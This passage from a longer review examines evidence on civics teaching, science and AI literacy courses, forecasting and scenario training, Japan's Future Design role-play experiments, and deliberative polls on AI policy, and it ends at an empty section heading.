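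The estimated effect of the test was a 0.2 percentage point fall in turnout, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 4.2. The test may therefore have raised or lowered turnout by a few points, but a large effect is unlikely. Respondents reported their own voting, only one presidential election had taken place since the test was introduced, and some states barely enforced the test.

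Schools built around citizenship have done better on turnout. Democracy Prep, which began in New York, is a network of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Its pupils visit legislators, urge passers-by to vote on election day and design a project to tackle a social problem. The schools admit applicants by lottery, which allowed *A Life Lesson In Civics* (Education Next, 2019) to compare winners with losers among 1,060 applicants. Winning the lottery raised turnout in the 2016 presidential election by 6 percentage points. But 44 per cent of winners enrolled, as did 19 per cent of losers, who got in by other routes, so winning raised enrolment by 25 points. Dividing 6 by 0.25 gives an effect of about 24 points for those who enrolled because they won. The researchers distrusted such a large figure from a small sample, and combined it with discounted results from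 earlier studies to reach an estimate of about 12 points.

This is one of the stronger results because the study used official voting data rather than people's own reports, although Chalkbeat's *Can schools encourage students to be more involved citizens?* (2018) mentions that Democracy Prep commissioned it. It is less clear that civics was responsible. Cohodes and Feigenbaum, in *Why Does Education Increase Voting?*, used lotteries at Boston charter schools and found that attending one raised voting in a student's first presidential election by six percentage points, from a base of 36 per cent. Girls accounted for the whole gain. According to Jung and Gopalan, the gain came largely through psychosocial skills. A student who learns to follow through on plans will vote more often but won't necessarily choose better.

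Local subjects may hold students' attention more than national ones. In *Making Civics Salient*, Dym (2026) gave each of 586 Philadelphia students one of four short articles about Covid-19 rules and then asked them to identify officials. Reading about a local official raised the share of correct answers by 31 or 46 percentage points, depending on the article, compared with 22 or 27 for a national official. Students who read a local article also felt more able to influence local government, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. However, they answered straight after reading, so Dym was partly testing reading comprehension. Nearly all of the extra confidence came from an article on businesses, although Dym had expected schools to matter more to students.

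Online civic education could reach far more people. ScienceBlog's *Online civic education can strengthen democratic values* describes a randomised trial with about 2,000 young adults in Tunisia, in which online material strengthened democratic values and people's intention to register to vote. However, acting on an intention is usually harder than forming one.

### Does knowing more science bring people closer to scientists?

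Knowing how a legislature works is different from being able to judge a reactor or a modified crop. For technologies like these, researchers have mostly asked whether people who know more science agree more with scientists, as the deficit model predicts. Allum and colleagues pooled surveys and found only a slight tendency in that direction. Such an average can hide groups whose views differ in opposite directions.

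In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and skill with numbers. They also asked them to rate the seriousness of the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and classified them by worldview. "Hierarchical individualists" favour clear lines of authority and think people should look after themselves, while "egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective responsibility. Overall, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried. Higher scores went with a little more concern among egalitarian communitarians and less among hierarchical individualists, so the two groups disagreed most among the highest scorers.

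Suppose two equal-sized groups rate the risk at 7 and 4.5 when their members know little science, and at 8 and 3 when they know a lot. The overall average falls only from 5.75 to 5.5, while the gap between the groups doubles from 2.5 to 5. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that knowledge makes almost no difference.

Kahan and colleagues argue that this behaviour is reasonable for each individual. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but she may lose her friends' respect if she holds the wrong one, so she has good reason to use whatever skill she has to defend her group's position. Caplan explains voters' comforting errors in much the same way, except that in Kahan's account education makes people better at defending their errors. Like the pooled surveys, Kahan's survey can't show that teaching someone science would push her further from the other side.

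The pattern also depends on the topic. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, used a long-running national survey to study six topics. Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but there was little sign of this on nanotechnology and genetically modified food. People who trusted science more were more likely to accept its findings on all six. Polarisation thus seems to follow once a topic has become tied to people's political or religious identity, and teaching about a new technology may work better before that happens.

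With genetically modified food, the problem is more often misplaced confidence. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked people how well they understood modified food and then gave them a quiz on science and genetics. As opposition became more extreme, people rated their own understanding higher and scored lower on the quiz. The researchers found a similar pattern in the United States, France and Germany, and again for gene therapy, but not for climate change. People who are sure they already understand a subject are unlikely to sign up for a course on it. But some opponents may object to corporate control of seeds, and a genetics quiz does not measure how well they have thought about that.

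In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) first showed that knowledge of genetic modification predicted attitudes to modified food better than general scientific knowledge did. They then ran a five-week experiment in which students who learned the science behind the technology became more favourable to modified food, more willing to eat it and less inclined to think it risky.

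Teaching has had a similar effect on views of climate change, even though the topic is polarised. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) found that hardly any Americans could explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Between 2 and 45 minutes of instruction on the mechanism improved participants' understanding and made both conservatives and liberals more likely to accept that the climate is changing.

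The findings of these experiments and Kahan's survey can all be right. People in a survey have picked up their knowledge over decades, largely from sources they chose, so what they know may be a result of their opinions as much as a cause. In an experiment, the teacher chooses the material and researchers randomly assign who receives it. The content also differs, because a general quiz covers topics such as electrons and antibiotics, while a lesson on gene transfer covers what people are worried about. A class can also become more favourable on average even if its few extreme opponents don't change their views.

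The experiments may also overstate how well teaching works. They are short, students can often guess which answer the teacher hopes for, and no opposing campaign is teaching the same people something else. Ranney and Clark found that misleading statistics made people less likely to accept climate change, so the openness that makes good lessons effective also makes people vulnerable to bad ones. A company promoting a dangerous product could also write a course that raised approval just as much, and researchers could not tell it from an honest course by surveying attitudes.

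### Courses on artificial intelligence

The best-known public course on AI is Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. It is free and online, requires no programming, and has attracted more than a million sign-ups. Early chapters explain what counts as AI, how a computer searches for a solution, and how to update a probability when new evidence arrives, and later ones introduce machine learning and neural networks, the layered systems behind most current AI. The final chapter covers social effects such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy and changes to work. It treats a takeover by machines as a distraction from real threats, a view many AI researchers would now dispute. A learner who finishes the course less worried about a takeover has adopted that view as well as learning the technical material.

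"AI literacy" covers both skill at using AI and knowledge of how it is governed, and people can have either without the other. Someone may be very good at getting useful work out of a chatbot without knowing how its maker tests it for dangerous abilities, who is liable if it causes harm, or what a licensing law would do. Knowledge of governance matters more for deciding how the technology should develop, but researchers have mostly measured how well people understand and use AI.

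Short lessons seem to raise AI literacy scores. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) reports that people who worked through interactive simulations improved on three of four topics, including fairness and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Static materials also helped on some topics, and the better format varied by topic. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants acted out the training of a language model. Afterwards, the 141 people in this group rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for a comparison group of 133, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell in both groups, by 0.43 and 0.37 points, perhaps because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations. The added literacy therefore made very little difference to trust. The literacy scores were also self-ratings, which can differ greatly from actual knowledge, as Fernbach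 found among opponents of genetically modified food.

Surveys don't show a simple link between how much people know about AI and how worried they are about it. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) found that people with higher AI literacy were somewhat more likely to see medical decisions by AI as helpful and fair, but literacy had no significant relation to how risky people thought such decisions were. The study relied on self-ratings, which may have been too crude to detect a link with perceived risk.

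Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in data from several countries and a series of further studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, even though they tended to see it as less capable and less ethical. The researchers think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to need a human, such as writing a poem. If so, a good course might make people less eager to use AI without making them more afraid of it. It might not change their political views at all, since a person can use a chatbot every day and still want the government to license it. None of these results concerns how governments should regulate AI.

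Research on persuasion comes closer to public decisions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two experiments with 3,208 people, in which some participants received a short warning about AI. The researchers registered their analysis in advance. The warnings cut the AI's effect on political attitudes and beliefs by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 37 to 60), and the reduction did not vary significantly between topics.

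That is a large reduction for such a brief lesson. But resisting persuasion is an improvement only when the argument is misleading. A voter who dismisses a sound argument about reactor safety has not become a better judge. The more useful skill is telling good arguments from bad ones. Researchers could test for this skill by having an AI give accurate arguments to some people and false ones to others, then checking whether a warning reduces the effect of the false ones more.

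### From lessons to public decisions

Researchers in civics, science and AI education have measured recall, reasoning, attitudes, trust, confidence, intention to vote, turnout and resistance to persuasion. None of these studies followed learners to a public decision and checked whether they decided better. The Democracy Prep study came closest, but it could show only that former pupils voted more often, not that they voted more wisely.

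Researchers could run such a study where many towns face a similar choice, for example whether to accept a waste site. They could offer a course in a randomly chosen half of the towns, ask residents of all the towns to predict the local effects, and score the predictions some years later. The main obstacle is that few people take voluntary courses. If 3 per cent of voters enrol, and the course makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the better option, that option's share of the town's vote rises by only 0.3 points. A trial with a few dozen towns could not detect so small a change, although it might decide a very close vote.

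Compulsory schooling avoids that problem because it reaches nearly everyone, but it brings a longer delay. Most of the students Green and colleagues followed took civics at about 15 or 16 and had lost their lead by around the time they were old enough to vote.

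## Trials of training people to think about the future

Foresight training is meant to fill the gap that Lippmann saw in civics teaching, but trainers disagree about what people need when they face a new problem. Some teach people to estimate probabilities, some have them invent several futures, and some ask them to speak for people who will live decades from now.

### An hour of probability training

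The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers who competed in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers went online and gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi losing office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the team randomly assigned some volunteers to a 45-minute lesson and others to none, then scored everyone's forecasts for the rest of the season. The lesson taught people to:

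- find a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and start from how often the event happened in them (the base rate)
- average several estimates, for example from polls, models and expert panels
- adjust the forecast when new evidence arrives, by as much as the evidence deserves
- check for common errors such as overconfidence, looking only for confirming evidence, and forgetting the base rate.

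Suppose a company announces that its new reactor will supply power by the end of next year (the figures in this example are invented). A forecaster finds that 10 of 50 similar reactors, or 20 per cent, met the date their builders had announced at this stage. This company has met 3 of its last 10 dates, or 30 per cent, so she averages the two and starts at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. Then the reactor passes a major safety test. Of the projects that finished on time, 90 per cent had passed the test by this point, compared with 30 per cent of those that finished late. A pass is three times as likely if the reactor is on schedule, so she triples her odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. She also checks whether her 50 reactors include those that builders abandoned, because leaving them out would make the base rate too high. If 50 per cent is right, her expected Brier score (the squared gap between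 forecast and outcome, where lower is better) is 0.25. Someone who trusted the announcement and forecast 90 per cent would have an expected score of 0.41.

Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in all four seasons. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent, though it gives a figure of 12 per cent for the second season. The gains were smallest in the last two seasons, at 6 and 7 per cent, even though the training by then included some political science. In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate, but use of the political science principles was not linked to greater accuracy. These findings are only correlational, because forecasters chose when to use each principle.

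An improvement of about 10 per cent is modest but useful. In the first season, people working alone scored 0.44 without training and 0.40 with the probability lesson on forecasts they made in a question's first week. The tournament's scale ran from 0 to 2, so these scores are 0.22 and 0.20 on the scale used so far. For a forecaster who answers only yes-or-no questions, is always equally confident, and judges their own reliability correctly, a score of 0.22 means picking the right answer about 67 per cent of the time, and 0.20 means about 72 per cent.

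Working in a team helped more than the training did. In the second season, on forecasts made in a question's final week, people working alone scored 0.26 without training and 0.24 with it, on the tournament's scale, where lower is better. Team members scored 0.16 either way. The superforecasters, whom the organisers had grouped into teams because their predictions the year before were unusually accurate, scored 0.07.

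These volunteers were very unlike an electorate. They all had a degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education, 83 per cent were men, and they had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to take part. In the fourth season both trained and untrained forecasters spent around four hours a week on the task, so the result involved more practice than "an hour of training" suggests. After the first season, the lesson helped people with high and low scores on reasoning tests about equally. This is encouraging, but such a group has a narrow range of ability.

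The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Nobody has shown that the lesson improves forecasts about 2070, and its first step is hardest to apply to a technology without precedent. Someone estimating the danger from very advanced AI might compare it with earlier machines, which people learned to manage, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which often went badly for other species. The two comparison classes give very different base rates, and a forecaster trained to use base rates may still have no good way to choose between them.

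Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find a similar problem among specialists. Forecasters of human-level AI have too few past forecasts with known outcomes to check their calibration, and people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data. The researchers recommend treating such forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, the way defence planners prepare for an invasion without first agreeing how likely it is.

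### Scenarios and futures literacy

In scenario exercises, people work out several ways events might go. This can help them notice a possibility they had missed. In its first season, the Good Judgment Project tested whether such exercises also improve forecasts by giving some forecasters a scenario lesson in place of the probability lesson. The scenario lesson taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, describe plausible best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the alternatives added up to 100 per cent.

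Forecasters who took the scenario lesson were more accurate than those who took no lesson. Chang and colleagues found that it worked about as well as the probability lesson, improving accuracy by 11 per cent compared with 10. Mellers and colleagues, who analysed a larger set of forecasters from the same season, found it less effective than the probability lesson. The organisers merged the two lessons the following year. The randomised evidence therefore suggests that scenario training can improve accuracy, at least when combined with instruction in probability.

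That last condition probably matters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, later one of the project's leaders, reported that experts who imagined detailed scenarios often raised the probability of each until the total was well above 100 per cent. Adding details makes a story easier to believe, even though each one makes the whole story less likely to be true.

UNESCO promotes a broader skill that it calls futures literacy, which means imagining several futures and noticing the assumptions behind them. Its workshops, called Futures Literacy Laboratories, usually have three stages. Participants first describe the future they expect and the one they would like, for example for old people's care in 2050. The organisers then give them an unfamiliar future that they neither expect nor want, perhaps a society with no retirement age and no separate profession of carer, and they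 work out how people would live in it. Finally, they compare this with their first answers, look for assumptions they had made without noticing, such as that care must be somebody's job, and draw up new questions about the present.

A workshop like this isn't meant to produce accurate predictions, so Brier scores would be an unfair test of it. But most of the evidence in UNESCO's own collection, *Transforming the Future* (2018), is case studies describing what participants said and how organisers interpreted it. These can show that someone noticed an assumption during the session. To show that the session made people better at noticing assumptions, researchers would have to give participants and a comparison group a new problem some months later, and have judges mark the answers without knowing who had attended. The tournament's trials of scenario training don't fill this gap, because they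 scored probabilities.

Expertise can make this kind of imagining harder. In *The future of ammonia use in 30 years*, five scientists who study nitrogen pollution role-played as people living in the 2050s and discussed ammonia as a carbon-free fuel. Some of them had trouble telling any story about a future they could not predict, because it would rest on arbitrary assumptions. Five people are too few to generalise from, and such reluctance is a virtue in a forecaster, but their difficulty suggests one reason to include laypeople when the task is to think of possibilities.

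### Bargaining with an imaginary generation

The scientists used a method from Future Design, a Japanese research programme that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped to found in the early 2010s. Its premise is that people not yet born cannot take part in negotiations, so someone alive today should speak for them.

In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea on students at a Japanese university. Groups of three took turns in a chain of five "generations", and a sixth group in each chain only received the results. The first group chose between taking 3,600 yen and taking 2,700 yen, then divided the money among themselves. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. If all five groups took the larger sum, they would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, a total of 9,000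 yen, compared with 2,700 each, or 13,500 in total, if they all took the smaller. Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones.

In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group, the "imaginary future generation", was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that member's pay, like everyone else's, depended on the present group's choice. These groups chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60 per cent), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28 per cent) for groups without such a member.

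The representatives also seem to have influenced the others. Of the ordinary members who sat with a representative, 54 per cent ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of people in groups without one. The role made the most difference in groups where at least one member was not "prosocial", meaning inclined to share fairly with strangers. None of the 9 such groups without a representative chose the sustainable option, compared with 13 of the 21 that had one. The role made little difference where all three members were prosocial.

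Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 groups provide less evidence than 60 independent groups would. If we count each chain once, the averages are 1.4 sustainable choices out of five without representatives and 3.0 with them. The difference is still sizeable, but it is based on twelve chains. Kamijo and colleagues also point out that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that players could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

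The first large replication outside Japan mostly failed. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran a version of the game with 504 people in Bangladesh. In Dhaka, about 30 per cent of groups chose the sustainable option, and adding a representative made no difference. In farming villages, 36 of 42 groups chose it with a representative and 31 of 42 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most village groups chose sustainably even without a representative, so adding one could not help much.

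The researchers then strengthened the treatment. In the new version, which Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023) describe in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, all three members first play the next generation and say what they want the present one to do, then return to their own roles and decide. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reports that this raised the share of sustainable choices in Dhaka to over 80 per cent. But people who have just asked for restraint in front of two others may find it embarrassing to take the money minutes later. Similar pressure may explain a result from Nepal, where Saijo reports that sustainable choices rose from 64 to 85 per cent when players knew their reasons would be made public and kept for later generations. Governments could deliberately use that pressure by publishing the reasons for long-term decisions.

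### Which later people, and at what cost?

Recent experiments have used much larger samples and tested what makes people care about later generations. In *When money is not enough*, Testori (2026) had over 2,000 people manage a shared resource across two experiments. People were more likely to use the resource sustainably when they knew a later generation would be affected. A moderate payment for restraint did not have this effect alone, but combining it with that knowledge worked best.

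People's concern for later generations also depends on who those people are. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, sorted 1,393 people by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then had each play a short online version of the Japanese game. When the next player would come from their own group, 58 per cent made the sustainable choice, compared with 49 per cent when they knew nothing about the next player and 41 per cent when that player would come from the other group. The same pattern appeared among 1,781 Japanese participants who imagined that the later players would be Japanese or Chinese, though no money was at stake this time. If a preference for one painter can shift choices by 17 points, a person speaking for "the future" may be speaking for the future of her own town or country. That is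 a serious limitation when the subject is AI or engineered viruses, whose harms may fall mostly on people elsewhere.

Greater concern doesn't always change what people support. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) described two possible climates in 2050 to American parents, one after strong policies and one after weak ones. One group read a factual report, another read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger from the future, and a third read AI-written letters in the voice of their own child as an adult. Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations. But support for a package of climate policies was almost identical in all three groups, and the increases in donations, of 3 and 4 percentage points, were small enough to be due to chance.

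The analysis covered the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios, 659 of them in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. Parents who stayed for both letters may have differed from those who dropped out, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. The letters may also have had the unwelcome side effect of making the good outcome seem less likely. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that a method meant to increase concern can also change how likely people think an outcome is.

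Powdthavee and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in 63 countries, in which writing a letter to a future generation was among the most effective ways to raise support for climate policy. Perhaps people have to do some of the imagining themselves. That would fit the results from Dhaka, where playing the role of the next generation worked but listening to someone else speak for it did not.

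### The town of Yahaba

Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, was the first to use the method for real planning. In 2015 the national government had asked local authorities for a vision of 2060. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) presents the exercise as a first attempt to bring future interests into a town's deliberations. Over six months, some residents planned from the present, while others looked back from 2060, imagining they had travelled there without ageing. This second group wore traditional festival coats to help them stay in role.

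Saijo reports that the present-day groups mostly projected current worries forward, such as a shortage of nursing homes. The imaginary future generation proposed turning a local mountain, which had inspired Kenji Miyazawa's story about a galactic railway, into a nature park dedicated to the author. In a later exercise on the water supply, the same residents proposed higher water rates, and the town later raised them. In 2018 the mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" and set up an office for long-term strategy.

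The proposal to raise water rates is the most interesting outcome, since the residents would have to pay more themselves. But they had also learned about the water supply, and might have accepted an increase after any careful discussion of ageing pipes. Without a similar town that held the discussion but left out the role-play, we can't tell which of the two led to the proposal. The nature park is even harder to interpret, because although it is more imaginative than a nursing home, the people of 2060 may prefer the nursing home.

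Saijo reports that separate present and future groups can end in deadlock, so many exercises now have each participant take both perspectives in turn. Often, participants judge decisions made by earlier generations in between. Kyoto, Matsumoto and other places have tried versions of the method, and Japan's finance ministry promotes it. In Suita, near Osaka, Hara, Naya and colleagues (2023) ran four sessions with residents and officials on the city's environmental plan and measured how their perceptions changed. Such measurements are better evidence than anecdotes, but they still cover only what participants think at the end of a workshop.

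Evidence on lasting effects is scarce. Ghinna and Kotani (2025), in *Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs*, reviewed 119 papers on future generations and sustainability and found few that tracked changes in behaviour over the long term. The research is also concentrated in Japan, and Saijo, who invented the method, co-wrote 23 of the papers. The method therefore needs more testing by other researchers.

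### Accuracy, concern and scale

Expected value is calculated by multiplying *p*, the chance of each outcome, by *v*, how much the outcome matters. Probability training is meant to improve *p*, while role-play mainly affects *v*. The Good Judgment Project scored only forecasts, so its results don't show whether trained people cared more about later generations. The Future Design games tested concern for later generations but not forecasting, because players knew exactly how much each choice would cost the next group. No trial described here showed an improvement in both *p* and *v*.

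Greater concern for future people can make a decision worse if it rests on a wrong prediction. A representative of the people of 2080 might demand the closure of every nuclear power station to spare them the waste, but leave them a hotter climate. The representative also has to guess what those people will want. When a technology is disputed, both sides can claim to speak for future people, one because it fears a disaster and the other because it fears losing a cure.

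Probability training would be easy to offer widely, since the lesson is short and works online. Its value to an electorate is less certain than its value to an individual. Errors that differ from person to person mostly cancel out in a very large crowd, so the lesson would help mainly by reducing an error that most people share, such as overestimating the chance of dramatic events because they forget the base rate. Teaching everyone a badly chosen comparison class would increase shared error.

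Role-play is harder to spread. The Japanese game had one representative of future generations for every two ordinary members, and the version that worked in Dhaka gave everyone that role. Voters in a secret ballot don't have to bargain or explain themselves. Researchers have tried to build concern for the future into the ballot through Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes on behalf of their children, but Saijo notes that it has not worked in laboratory tests. Writing a letter to a future generation is the most promising exercise that millions of people could do alone.

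A council or citizens' assembly could use the stronger methods more easily, by having some members represent future people or having every member speak for both present and future people. Its members would then have to persuade people who had not done the exercise. In Yahaba, the residents who took part proposed the higher water rates, which everyone else in the town also had to pay.

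## Experiments in which citizens deliberate

Yahaba's residents combined role-play with learning and discussion. To study the effects of learning and discussion alone, researchers often use deliberative polls, a method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin. The aim is to learn what the public would think if everyone had time to study and discuss an issue, as Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx explain in *DeliberationBench* (2026).

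### From the first questionnaire to the second

In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe what happened in the United States:

1. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 adults from its online panel, who rated proposals about chatbots from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
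2. Of these, 1,357 were interested in a weekend of discussion. The organisers invited 968 of them and put the other 389 in a control group, which would only answer questionnaires.
3. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had checked these materials.
4. Participants discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Each group drafted questions for panels of experts with competing views.
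5. After the weekend, 393 participants and 238 members of the control group answered the questionnaire again.

The control group matters because opinions can change for reasons other than the event. A news story may break between the two questionnaires, or the first questionnaire may start people thinking. If average support for a proposal rises from 5.0 to 6.0 among participants and from 5.0 to 5.7 in the control group, only 0.3 of the one-point rise is due to the event.

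With this adjustment, most of the effects of the chatbot forum were too small to detect. Among Americans, changes in ratings differed significantly between participants and the control group on 4 of 36 proposals, when about two would be expected by chance. The figure was 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. The largest American shift, of 0.6 points, was against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Chang and colleagues argue that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of counter-arguments is also worth knowing. That is reasonable, but where opinions changed little, an ordinary survey would have given much the same answer for far less money.

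### America in One Room

The best-known national case, America in One Room, brought together 523 registered voters for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, and a control group of more than 800 people answered the same questions. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80 to about 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from about 60 to about 20 per cent.

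Most shifts were much smaller. Hewitt and colleagues looked at questions from this poll and later American ones, including two follow-ups with 962 people on climate and energy and 582 on democratic reform. Across these questions, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. (They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019, so their average misses some of the largest shifts.)

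In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that participants still differed from the control group in how they voted about a year later. They think the weekend had made people more engaged with politics. None of this shows that participants judged better, since two parties can converge on a mistaken view.

### Polls on artificial intelligence

Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, list 54 discussions that had at least 100 participants and took place on Stanford's video platform by the end of 2025. About a dozen concerned AI, including these:

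| Poll | Where | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian experiment, 2022 | Norway | 224, including a comparison group | AI in the public sector |
| Meta, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | How chatbots should behave |
| Meta, October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 911 | AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user |
| Stanford, October 2025 | United States, plus an extra sample from Colorado | 254 | Colorado's AI law |
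| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | AI agents |
| Meta, November 2025 | United States | 319 | AI glasses and other wearable devices |

Technology companies helped to organise most of these experiments. Meta ran its own forums with Stanford. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the Industry-Wide Forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names the companies and some of the outside groups that vetted the briefing materials, but not the funders.

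The clearest figures on learning come from the AI glasses forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), where participants learned terms better than they learned how the models work. The share who could pick out an accurate description of "frontier AI", the most advanced models, rose from 51 to 79 per cent. For "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes produce, it rose from 38 to 55 per cent. But the share who could say how AI models learn rose only from 40 to 47 per cent, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use only from 12 to 13 per cent. The report does not give these figures for the control group, so some of the gains may come from seeing the questions twice.

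Opinions also shifted. Opposition to glasses that automatically decide when to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent. "Don't know" answers fell from 13 to 4 per cent, a change about half as large, so the forum seems to have helped people form opinions as well as change them. Support for having no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 36 to 24 per cent. Yet participants became more positive about AI in general, and the share who said it was good for their lives rose from 38 to 47 per cent.

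This rise in optimism appeared in all nine countries where Meta held its AI forums, ranging from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. But the share of new participants in the American forums who began with a positive view fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2025. Americans' opinion of AI apparently fell more over those two years than a weekend of discussion raised it.

The glasses forum included a small test of civic foresight. Participants rated the same proposals again for a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. Their answers barely changed. After deliberating, 86 per cent wanted users to control what the glasses record today, and 83 per cent wanted the same in the imagined future. People may hold this preference firmly, or one sentence about the future may not be enough to make them imagine it, in which case a fuller exercise, like those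 in Future Design, might have produced different answers.

At the Industry-Wide Forum, participants supported using AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses when the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. The Colorado poll dealt more directly with public policy, because its proposals came from a state law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The poll also had a control group of 340 people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

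The Norwegian experiment had the best design. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024), Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues asked participants about using AI to help decide where refugees should live, who should join a welfare-to-work programme and which prisoners should get parole. People who had learned about these uses became more supportive of them overall. Gelauff and colleagues explain that the experiment compared them with people who had also deliberated, but on a different topic. Both groups had therefore been willing to turn up, which is not true of an ordinary control group. As with the lessons on modified food, we can't tell whether the participants' greater support was wise.

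### Does discussion make a crowd more accurate?

Most questions in deliberative polls have no right answer to check. Two well-known experiments used questions that do, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. The students sat in groups of twelve, gave five estimates for each question, and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they could see the group's average or everyone's guesses on some questions, and nothing on others. When they saw other people's guesses, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the crowd's answer did not become more accurate.

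Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60, then each moves halfway towards the average of 30. Their guesses are now 20, 25 and 45. The average is still 30, so it is no more accurate than before. But if the true value is 50, it was inside the original range of guesses and is outside the new one. An official who took the narrower range as a sign of certainty would be misled.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) reported a more hopeful result in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of everyone's first guesses. Even the average from only four groups, or 20 people, was more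 accurate than the average of all the first guesses.

The designs differ in two ways. The Zurich students saw numbers without reasons, so they could copy a guess but not find out whether it came from knowledge. In Buenos Aires, someone who remembered visiting the tower, or who could estimate its height from the number of floors, could explain this to the others. The Buenos Aires groups also worked separately. Everyone at one table might adopt the same mistake, but it could not spread to other tables, so the tables' errors could still partly cancel out.

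In a deliberative poll, as in the Buenos Aires experiment, people give reasons in separate small groups. However, every group in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing and hears the same experts, so a mistake in the briefing can reach all of them. Both experiments also asked about facts that somebody already knew. Discussion may help less with a forecast about a new technology, because no one in the group knows the answer yet.

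### Who talks, who turns up and who sets the questions

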